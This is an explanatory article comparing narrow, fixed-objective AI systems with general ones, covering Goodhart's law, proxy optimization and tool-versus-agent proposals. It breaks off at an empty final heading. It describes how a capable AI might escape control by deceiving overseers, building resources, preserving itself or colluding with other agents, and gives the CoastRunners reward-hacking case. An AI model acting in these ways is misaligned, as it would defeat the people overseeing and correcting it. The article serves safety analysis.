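# Are narrow AI systems with fixed objectives safer than general ones?

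## What do "narrow", "fixed objective" and "safer" mean?

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, ranking search results or spotting fraudulent card payments. A general system, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks or be adapted to do them. Many people assume that narrow systems are safer, and some have proposed that companies build only narrow ones.

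The assumption that narrow AI systems are safer is hard to test because its terms are ambiguous. In everyday use, "narrow" covers at least four properties: how many tasks a system can do, whether its objective is fixed, whether it plans ahead, and how much it can do without a person's approval. A system can be narrow in one of these ways but not the others, so an argument that holds for one may not hold for another. "Safer" is also ambiguous, since a system can have fewer accidents than another but be easier to misuse.

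### Breadth of competence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as AI that performs one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results, classifying animal species or playing chess.

The difference between narrow and general systems usually starts in training. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build each kind. For a task-specific system, the developer starts with a task and a set of examples. Each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as a loan application with whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the answers. A new task usually means building a new model from scratch.

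To build a general system, developers start with a huge body of text and no particular task. They hide words in the text and adjust the model until it fills them in well, using the hidden words as the right answers. To fill in words in arbitrary sentences, the model has to form an internal representation of how words relate, which it can then use for translation, coding, summarising and many other tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a general system that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions.

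Wang and colleagues still count a general model as general after someone fine-tunes it (trains it a little more) for a single prediction task. By that definition, a bank that adapts an LLM to screen loan applications is using a general system for a narrow job. But the way a system was trained is only a rough guide to its breadth. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, learned partly by playing against itself, not just by matching labelled answers. It is still very narrow, because it can only play Go.

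Breadth is also a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade it from 0 to 5 in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. AlphaGo gets a 1 for mastering a single task. A Waymo driverless car gets a 2, because driving is a bundle of related tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, gets a 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, presents this scale as a correction to an earlier one with only two classes, "narrow" and "general". The two words are still useful shorthand as long as readers don't expect a sharp line between them.

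### Fixed and revisable objectives

A fixed objective is a score or rule, set in advance, that a system pursues and does not itself revise. For a chess program, it is winning the game. For a feed ranker, the software that orders posts on a social network, it is often predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time.

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of what people want, which might be satisfaction or news worth knowing. Misalignment is the gap between what a system pursues and what the people it serves or affects want. Proxies are a common source of that gap, and optimizing hard for one can widen it. A chess program has almost no gap, because winning is what the player wants from it. So a fixed objective does not guarantee misalignment, and much depends on how well people can write down what they want.

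A "fixed" objective is one that the system itself cannot change, though the company running it can. Engineers at a social network can rewrite the ranking formula whenever they like. Until they do, the ranker applies the same formula to every user and cannot detect whether the formula is bad.

LLMs are harder to classify because they go through several stages. Developers often refine them by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that makes actions that earn more reward more likely. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two sources of reward. One is an objective check, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct, which gives a fixed score. The other is people's ratings of the model's answers. These bring human judgement into training, but if a developer trains a second model to imitate the ratings, that model is another proxy. Once the LLM is in use, users give it tasks in ordinary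 language and can change them halfway through. An LLM trained on a fixed score can therefore still take revisable objectives in use. How much the training score still shapes the finished model's behaviour is a contested empirical question.

### Planning, and acting without approval

A traditional chess engine plans by considering a move, the opponent's possible replies and its own answers to those. It scores the positions at the end of each line and plays the move that leads to the best of them. A typical feed ranker estimates the chance that a user will click on, share or reply to each candidate post, combines those estimates into one score per post, and sorts the posts by score, without planning ahead. Some platforms have trained rankers to count later visits as well, which is a rudimentary way of looking ahead, but rankers still mostly predict and sort.

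Both systems are narrow and have fixed objectives, but only the chess engine plans. Someone who trusts narrow systems because they cannot scheme is assuming that they don't plan, and narrowness does not guarantee that.

Human approval is a separate matter again. It matters most for agents, systems that take actions over several steps towards a goal with little human input between them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They define five levels by the role left to the user:

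- operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help
- collaborator, who shares the planning and the work
- consultant, who gives feedback while the agent leads
- approver
- observer, who only watches

One paper sketches how a single agent, with the same model, tools and request for research on the economic effects of generative AI, could run at different levels of autonomy. A very capable agent can stop and ask before each step, and a much less capable one, with access only to a calculator, can run all day without supervision.

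Organisations are starting to treat an agent's capability and its permission to act separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes one scale for what an agent is able to do and another for how much autonomy its operator allows. The permission often matters more to the outcome. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Permission can also change over time, because some of an agent's freedom comes from its users' habits. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study by Anthropic of its coding agent. Experienced users tended to switch to automatic approval, and some let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a stretch, though they also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong.

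Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles show how much these properties can differ within a single system. Besides breadth, they grade a system's autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its efficacy, which is roughly how much it can change in an environment that matters. The Waymo car, which weighs about two tonnes and plans and acts without human approval, is narrower than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores higher on autonomy (4 against 2), efficacy (4 against 2) and goal complexity (4 against 3).

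### The four combinations

The two properties people most often confuse are a system's breadth and whether its objective is fixed. A system can be narrow or general, with an objective that is fixed or not, and there are real systems with each of the four combinations.

| Combination | Example | Where its objective comes from | Does it plan? | Does it act without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, fixed | AlphaGo | The probability of winning, set by its designers | Yes | Yes, within a game |
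| Narrow, revisable | Nest Learning Thermostat | The household's own adjustments of the dial | Hardly | Yes |
| General, fixed | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, during training | Automatic checks of its answers, mostly in mathematics and code | Partly, by reasoning in steps | It only writes answers |
| General, revisable | Claude Code | The user's current instruction | Yes | As far as the user allows |

The thermostat is the least familiar kind of case. It has one job, but it works out the target temperature from what people do, and it treats a turn of the dial as information about what they prefer. A more ambitious version of this idea, inverse reinforcement learning, reconstructs an objective from observed behaviour.

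DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an LLM that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, had a fixed objective only during training, when nothing but an automatic score shaped it. Users of the finished model set their own tasks when they type in questions.

Logically, a revisable objective is just a fixed one at a higher level, such as "do whatever the user asks". The distinction still matters in practice because people can redirect the thermostat or the coding agent by showing or telling it something, whereas they would have to rebuild AlphaGo to redirect it.

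Public arguments tend to compare something like AlphaGo with something like Claude Code. These systems differ in both breadth and how fixed their objectives are, so we cannot tell from the comparison which property is responsible for any difference in safety.

### What "safer" compares

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and both are needed to compare systems. Suppose one system causes a thousand small harms a year at $1,000 each, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost is $1 million a year for the first and $10 million for the second, yet the second would almost certainly have caused no harm after ten years. Past records can therefore mislead in any comparison between a system with frequent minor failures and one whose worst failure has never happened.

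The harms themselves fall into three kinds.

**Accident** here means harm that nobody intended. This is broader than the usual notion of a malfunction, which Bengio and colleagues define as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. If a feed ranker raises engagement as its developers hoped but also makes some users miserable, it has caused an accident without malfunctioning. Leaving out such harms would make systems with fixed objectives, in particular, look safer than they are.

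**Misuse** is harm that someone uses the system to bring about on purpose.

**Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer stop or redirect an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define it in terms of general-purpose AI, which suits an assessment of general systems. Using their definition to compare general systems with narrow ones would settle the question in advance, so the broader definition above is better here.

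A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a claim that one kind of system is "safer" is incomplete unless it specifies the harm. A feed ranker can't help a fraudster clone a voice, but a flaw in its objective can affect millions of people in a day. An LLM may understand what a user meant and so avoid a mistake that a cruder program would make, but the same breadth lets it help with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues find that the legal concerns also differ. For task-specific systems in hiring, credit and housing, the concerns are fairness, transparency and accountability. General systems can raise all of those when used for the same decisions, and they add others, including fraud by impersonation and help with chemical or biological weapons.

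### Why raw incident counts mislead

The obvious way to settle the matter would be to count incidents. The number of incidents in any database, however, is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = harm per use × amount of use × chance that a harm gets recorded

Only harm per use bears on safety, and the other two can swamp it.

Driverless cars illustrate this well because, unusually, someone has measured how much they are used. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, covers crashes reported from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough that a driver would normally tell the police. Waymo had 89, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and all other companies combined 10. Waymo's higher count doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous, because the count depends on how far they drove. Its cars covered about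 50 million miles with no driver and had 64 of the crashes in that mode, or about 1.3 per million miles. After matching for place and period, IIHS put the rate 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Outsiders can't calculate rates for the other companies because those companies do not publish their mileage.

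The chance that a crash is recorded also varies. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. According to IIHS, human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported.

Databases of AI incidents have these problems in a worse form. The two best known count different things. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists harms as incidents and dangers that have not yet caused harm as "hazards", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The OECD monitor groups news stories within a four-day window, so an event that stays in the news for months can appear as several incidents.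 *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that such databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world.

A newer catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), collects 487 public records of failures and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents. Among the records where a generative system itself acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues rightly do not conclude from this that autonomy multiplies harm roughly sevenfold. The records come from different sources. Researchers found or demonstrated 285 of the weaknesses, and only 5 of those records involved real harm, compared with 179 of the 202 that came from actual attacks and failures. The mix of sources differs sharply between autonomy levels, and nobody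 knows how many agents of each type were running. The registry also excludes non-generative systems that rank things or decide eligibility, so it omits a large class of narrow systems.

Narrow AI systems have been used far more than general ones. Search engines and feed rankers had served more than a billion people for about a decade before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they have had far longer to build up a record of harm. Attention has since shifted toward general systems. When more than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, the consensus they published covered general systems and left out narrow ones, including self-driving cars. Use is also hard to compare because miles driven, posts shown and conversations held can't be converted into a common unit. The most informative comparisons are therefore those in which a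 narrow and a general system do the same job, or the same system runs with one property changed.

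## Why would a narrow system be safer?

The best argument for narrow systems is that they are less likely to escape their operators' control. Escaping would require several abilities at once, and narrow systems usually lack most of them. People can also specify and test a single task more thoroughly than an open-ended one, which should help prevent everyday failures too.

### What an escape would take

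Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has also written about escape with a different group of researchers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, sketch how a very capable system might go about it. The system would plan carefully and build up resources, gain influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and eventually deprive people of the means to stop it. On their account, it would need roughly four things:

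- a model of its overseers, good enough to predict what they will notice and to deceive them
- long plans, since a takeover would have many steps
- skills that transfer between fields, so that it can write software, break into computers and persuade people
- reach into the world, through the internet, money, machines or people who act on its output

Two famous narrow systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, do badly on this list. AlphaFold is a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

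| What an escape needs | AlphaGo | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| A model of its overseers | No, only of the board and the opponent's possible moves | No |
| Long plans | Yes, but only sequences of Go moves | No |
| Skills that transfer | No | Not beyond the structure of biological molecules |
| Reach into the world | It chooses moves in a game | It outputs a structure, which scientists may act on |

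AlphaGo is the harder case, because it has a goal and plans towards it. Bengio and his co-authors expect many goal-directed systems to preserve themselves, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. In principle that includes winning at Go, because AlphaGo can't win once it is switched off. But AlphaGo's model of the world is just the rules of Go, which take about a page of code. The rules don't include a power supply or human operators, so AlphaGo can't consider a plan to keep itself switched on. More computing power would make it better at Go without changing this.

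An escape needs all four items and AlphaGo lacks three, so the argument holds even if one entry in the table is wrong. General systems come much closer to having all four but still fall short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, although evidence for these capabilities is growing and some models already use the ones they have in certain scenarios.

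A narrow system's safety depends more on which skills it lacks than on how many. A program that can only break into computers is narrow, but it has one of the most useful skills for an escape. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest using a general system with no goals of its own to generate training data for a narrow one, in a field far from hacking and persuasion. They think such a narrow system could not escape by itself, even if it were superhuman at its job. But if it is an agent that tries to preserve itself, they think it might team up with other agents whose skills complement its own, or find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

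### Testing a single task

When a system has one job, people can define a right answer in advance and count how often the system gives one. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) base their case for narrow systems in policing on this fact. They argue that developers can hardly build one without doing much of the safety work.

For example, the developers of a program that judges whether two photographs show the same face can calculate its error rate from labelled pairs like those they trained it on. They can break that rate down by ethnicity, sex or age to look for bias, and alter parts of a photograph to see which ones affect the result. Because the output is a single score, a police force can write down who decides what to do with it. Other forces can also learn from that force's findings, because the task is the same everywhere.

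Suppose the force asks an LLM to summarise a witness statement. Every sentence of the summary can be true while the detail that matters is missing, and there is no agreed correct summary to compare it with. Bias may appear only in word choice, such as describing one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". If an officer asks why the model stressed a point, it will produce a fluent explanation, but studies that Relins and Birks cite find that such explanations often don't reflect what determined the output. The officer can check the summary properly only by reading the whole statement, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

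Narrow systems take good data, specialist engineers and time to build, so police forces acquire few of them and auditors have some chance of keeping up. But putting an LLM to a new use takes about as much effort as writing a prompt. Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer a narrow tool wherever someone can build one, and to pause operational use of general models until researchers have evidence about specific police tasks. They would count a product as general if any step in it relies on a general model, even if the product looks narrow.

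Much of this argument is about open-ended output, though, which a narrow system can also produce. A model that could only summarise witness statements would be just as hard to mark as an LLM. And a force that uses an LLM for a yes-or-no question with a checkable answer can measure its errors by ethnicity or age in the usual way. Generality does cause some of the difficulty, because the developer may change the model after the force has tested it, outsiders usually can't inspect its internals, and staff can put it to an untested use in seconds.

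A testable system can still be unsafe. Relins and Birks concede that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, where researchers have documented failures in face analysis, predictions of reoffending and predictive policing. Researchers could document these failures partly because the tasks were narrow enough to measure. That is an advantage of narrow systems, but it helps only if somebody tests them and acts on the results.

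### Tool AI and AI services

Several writers have turned intuitions like these into proposals for what to build. Most of the proposals restrict something other than breadth.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the relevant part. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. Karnofsky describes such software as working in two steps. It first calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given its data. Then a tool displays the answer and the reasons for it, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the steps, they can always write the second one as a display. Such a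 program might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive users deliberately.

Karnofsky proposed a "tool-AGI", a general system that would answer questions about anything. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks.) In his view, it would be safer because a person would decide whether to act on its answers.

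Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied a month later. LessWrong's *Tool AI*, a reference page on the forum where much of this debate took place, summarises his reply as a list of ways in which tools raise similar problems of specification and safety. One problem is that the summary a tool displays leaves most things out, and may omit the drawback that people would have cared about. Armstrong (2014) raises another in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is itself one of those resources, and may be the most effective, so the best plan may well be to let it act as an agent. The person can refuse, but has to recognise that the plan involves this and accept a worse one.

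*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, which comes closer to a world of narrow systems. General ability belongs to a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task, such as translating text or designing a component. When people want something new, other services develop it. Agents exist, but as one product among many, and progress does not have to depend on any of them. Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe service that could become superhuman.

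A narrow system doesn't have to be ignorant to be safe. Drexler argues that a translation system can draw on extensive knowledge of the world to translate better while its task stays bounded. He also admits that AI services would bring ample risks, since they could empower bad actors, make addictive products and help people build dangerous agents. He leaves open how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging in the collection of services as a whole.

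### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger lies in systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. His chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples that fall well short of this. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre says managing them takes major effort. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems with all three, and give developers of more limited systems some protection from that liability.

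The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark promotes the same scheme. He counts AlphaFold and self-driving cars among the controllable tools because each has only one or two of the properties, according to an AI-generated summary of his Lisbon talk, Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025).

To escape human control, an AI system would need generality, autonomy and high intelligence. Without generality, it lacks the necessary range of skills. Without autonomy, it depends on people to carry out its plans, and without high intelligence, people can outwit it. Keeping a system narrow is therefore one of three ways to prevent an escape.

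Karnofsky and Tegmark define "tool" differently. A self-driving car carries out its own decisions, so Karnofsky's test makes it an agent, while Tegmark calls it a tool because it can only drive. A brilliant chatbot that only answers questions would be a tool by both definitions, even though it isn't narrow. Someone who supports "tool AI" may therefore be asking for narrow systems, for systems that don't act, or for either.

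### Scientist AI: general but not an agent

Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness, which is a preference for some outcomes over others. They claim that a dangerous loss of control requires all three. AlphaGo has a goal but little knowledge and very few possible actions. Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, would have extensive general knowledge but no goals, and it could only answer questions with probabilities.

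It would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the available data, and a second component, the inference machine, uses them to estimate the probability of any proposed answer to any question. The world model weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

weight of a theory ∝ probability of the data if the theory is true × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

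If two theories fit the data equally well and one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. The inference machine then averages over the theories instead of choosing one. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the data equally well, and only one predicts that a certain action will kill people. The machine would estimate a 50% chance of deaths, and a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would stop the action. A system that had chosen the other theory would have allowed it.

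The method matters for safety because each question has one correct probability, given the data and the weighting, so a fully trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. Actual training only approximates this ideal. When the paper came out, researchers had tried these methods only on small theories in particular domains, and nobody had shown that they would work at the scale of the leading models.

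If the proposal is sound, the risk of losing control depends more on whether a system is an agent than on how broad it is, and a narrow system gives up a lot of usefulness for protection that people could get another way. But a user could undo Scientist AI's protection quite easily by asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, feeding back what happened, and repeating, because the loop as a whole is an agent. Bengio and colleagues want another copy of the system to screen for dangerous requests, and they say laws and treaties would also be needed.

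### Would narrow systems stay narrow?

All these proposals depend on people continuing to build limited systems when less limited ones are available. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that they won't, for two reasons.

One reason to remove human approval from an AI system is economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, faster software can at most double the speed of the process. To go any faster, the owner has to remove the person. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, the human partners were increasingly the ones making the mistakes, even clicking on the wrong square, and losing games as a result.

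The other reason is that agents learn better. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, while an agent can collect the data it needs. AlphaGo began by learning to predict moves from human games, as a tool would. It then went from professional strength to superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never come up in the human games.

Drexler disagrees, arguing that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, and that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value that a set of services can't. Karnofsky instead argued that anyone reckless enough to race to build agents for power would also ignore advice on building them safely, so the sensible response is security measures that stop people from launching them.

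So far the market has moved as Gwern predicted, and the leading companies are building general agents because customers want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, claiming that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave like agents whether or not engineers want that. Governments can still resist commercial pressure, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents. A policy of building only tools would therefore need enforcement.

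Gwern's argument explains why tools become agents, but not why they become more general. AlphaGo became an agent and stayed as narrow as before. The pressure towards breadth has other causes. Bengio and colleagues point out that learning systems benefit greatly from exposure to many kinds of task, because what they learn in one field helps in others. General models are also much cheaper to apply to a new job, as the policing example shows. But specialised systems can still beat general ones in their own fields, so there will be some demand for them.

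#### Narrow parts, general whole

Narrowness can also disappear when systems are combined. Drexler and Aguirre both want people to assemble broad abilities from limited components, and Aguirre accepts that the combined system would be highly general and capable. He thinks it could remain strictly controllable because people could monitor how the parts work together, even if some parts are opaque.

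Whether a system built from narrow services is safer depends on what coordinates them. If a person decides which service to call and reads each result, there is a human check between steps. If an LLM decides, and it can call a chess engine, a protein predictor and a program that runs code, the result is a general agent, and the chess engine's narrowness doesn't make that agent any safer.

Parts might also coordinate without anyone arranging it. Bengio and colleagues warn that two agents would have reason to collude whenever that helped both reach their goals at people's expense. Drexler considers such collusion fragile and easy to disrupt. This disagreement is partly about design, because collusion needs parts that have goals and can affect one another. There is little opportunity for it among pure predictors whose outputs only people see, and much more in a market full of trading or negotiating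 agents.

#### Is tool AI safe only by definition?

Tegmark recommended tool AI in an October 2024 essay, and a reader asked how he would respond to arguments that it only looks safer than other AI. Tegmark answered that he had defined tool AI as AI that people can control. He wants the law to require companies to provide a quantitative guarantee that a system is controllable before they release it, much as makers of aircraft and medicines have to demonstrate safety.

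The reader objected that this makes tool AI safe by definition. Most people take a tool to be something that doesn't act on its own, but Tegmark's definition would include an independent agent as long as someone could control it. The reader said "build tool AI" then means little more than "build AI safely". Another reader said a harmless, controllable assistant could still write catastrophic code for anyone who asked. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would presumably ban unrestricted assistants too, while allowing more limited ones.

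Tegmark's standard makes sense as regulation. It puts the burden of proof on the companies, and Aguirre says the proof should include a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. But defining tool AI as whatever meets the standard gives up on the claim that a particular kind of system is safer. People still have to find out whether narrow systems meet the standard more often than general ones. For loss of control, narrow systems probably would, since it is far easier to show that AlphaGo can't deceive its operators than to show that an LLM can't.

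### Accidents and misuse

The main argument for narrow systems is that they lack abilities such as modelling their overseers, planning ahead and transferring skills. Most of these gaps have no bearing on accidents, because a program can hurt people without those abilities. It only needs a way to affect them, which depends on how people deploy it. AlphaGo is harmless mainly because it only chooses moves in a board game. A driverless car is also narrow, but it can kill someone. The argument that narrow systems are easier to test applies better to accidents, because measuring an error rate helps to prevent the kinds of accident the test covers. It helps much less against harms that nobody thought to measure.

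Narrow systems can be misused in fewer ways than general ones. Someone who stole AlphaGo could use it only to play Go. Scientist AI lacks this advantage. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use it to design bioweapons or tailor propaganda, even though it has no goals. Aguirre worries that powerful general tools give anyone expert skills, and he notes that users can usually remove the safeguards once a developer releases a model for public modification. But the advantage of a narrow system depends on its task, since one that designs toxic molecules or finds security flaws is still dangerous in the wrong hands.

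The argument about loss of control also has a gap, because people can cede control without any deception or planning by the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats loss of control as including cases where people passively cede it, as well as cases where AI systems undermine it. Gwern's example is drivers who follow satellite navigation, a very narrow system, until they have lost the skill to correct it.

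## How can a fixed objective do harm without any reasoning?

A system with a fixed objective can do harm without any of the abilities it would need to escape. It needs only a score that leaves out something people value and a procedure that keeps any change that raises the score. Any such procedure is an optimizer, even if it is three lines of code. A system that learns from the people it affects can do a second kind of harm, because it can raise its score by changing them.

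### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the better-known wording to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems about AI agents, gives four mechanisms behind the law. For a feed ranker that uses clicks as a proxy for satisfaction, they would look like this:

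- **Regressional:** clicks and satisfaction are imperfectly correlated, so the posts with the most clicks are partly those whose clicks overstate their worth.
- **Extremal:** among ordinary posts, more clicks may well go with more satisfaction, but the posts with the very most clicks may be clickbait, where the relationship breaks down.
- **Causal:** making links bigger raises clicks without making the posts any better.
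- **Adversarial:** publishers learn what the ranker rewards and write headlines to suit it.

Optimizing a proxy can be harmless or harmful, depending on the proxy's errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the score as the true value plus an error, and work out what happens to the true value as an optimizer selects higher scores. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and follow bell curves, and the true value has four times the error's variance. Then about 80% of a very high score is true value, and selecting higher scores keeps raising the true value. If the errors are occasionally enormous and the true value never is, the highest scores are almost all error, and further optimization barely raises the true value. In the worst case, the large errors also tend to occur where the true value is low. Selecting the highest scores then drives the true value towards its minimum.

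### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an optimizer's objective covers only some of the variables it can change, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

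Variables that the score omits reach extreme values because they usually compete with the scored variables for the same time, money or space. Sacrificing them doesn't lower the score, so the optimizer keeps doing it as long as it raises the score at all.

Suppose a help desk has ten units of effort to split between speed (x) and accuracy (y). The true value of its work is √x + √y, so the first units of effort on each add the most value. Managers measure only √x. A simple program moves a little effort from one to the other, keeps the change if √x rises, and undoes it otherwise.

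| Effort on speed (x) | Effort on accuracy (y) | Measured score (√x) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the program starts from an even split, the score rises by 41% and the true value falls by 29%. The program doesn't plan or deceive anyone, and its calculations don't include accuracy.

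Most of the damage comes late. Moving the first unit of effort from accuracy to speed barely lowers the true value, while moving the last unit causes nearly two thirds of the total loss and less than a fifth of the gain in score. If the help desk starts with one unit on speed and nine on accuracy, the program at first raises the true value from 4.00 to 4.47, then lowers it. Managers who judged the program by its first month could reasonably conclude that it worked.

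Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were above that minimum, the optimizer could reduce it to get more of an included attribute, so it would not have settled yet.

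How bad the final state is depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Effort on accuracy cannot fall below zero, which is why the loss in the example stops at 29%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, it is enough that:

- the attributes compete for limited resources
- each extra amount of an attribute adds less and less value relative to its cost
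- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough

An optimizer can cause an arbitrarily large loss if its proxy objective omits an attribute that can fall low enough. This holds for any optimization method that eventually maximizes the proxy.

Their illustration is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers score the system on revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designers measure, so choosing better metrics only delays the loss.

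The proof does not depend on how many tasks the system can do. A narrow system meets its conditions if the system's one task uses up something that people value but its score leaves out.

### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the system leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard because the omitted attributes are often ones nobody thought to list.

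The other option is to keep changing the objective. At each check, people work out which attributes matter most to them in the current state and tell the system to optimize those until the next check. At the help desk, managers would start measuring accuracy as soon as it became the scarcer of the two. If they check each time one unit of effort moves, the split of effort never gets worse than six to four and the true value never drops below 4.45. If five units can move between checks, accuracy is already at zero by the first check.

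The guarantee therefore holds only if the system changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and gives up an omitted attribute only to gain a measured one. If the system might simply destroy things, the only safe policy in the model is to switch it off at once. People also have to remain able to change the objective, which a more capable system might have reason to prevent.

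A fixed objective is therefore less dangerous when the people running the system revise it often. A social network can reduce the danger by rewriting its ranking formula every month, as long as its engineers look at more than the score when they decide what to change.

### The boat that never finished its race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic example in a real program. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

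The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each pass for when they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Trial and error is enough to produce it. The agent learned to circle because circling earned more points than racing. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to a shaping reward, which gives points for steps towards a goal so that an agent learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best. A better learning algorithm would not have helped, because circling was the better strategy under the given rules.

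OpenAI suggested training agents to imitate human players or giving them occasional human feedback, both of which add information that the score lacks. It also suggested that an agent could infer a common-sense objective from many similar games, but this could fail in a new setting. An agent that had learned from racing games that leaving the road carries little penalty might also leave the road where the stakes were higher.

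### Changing the people who supply the score

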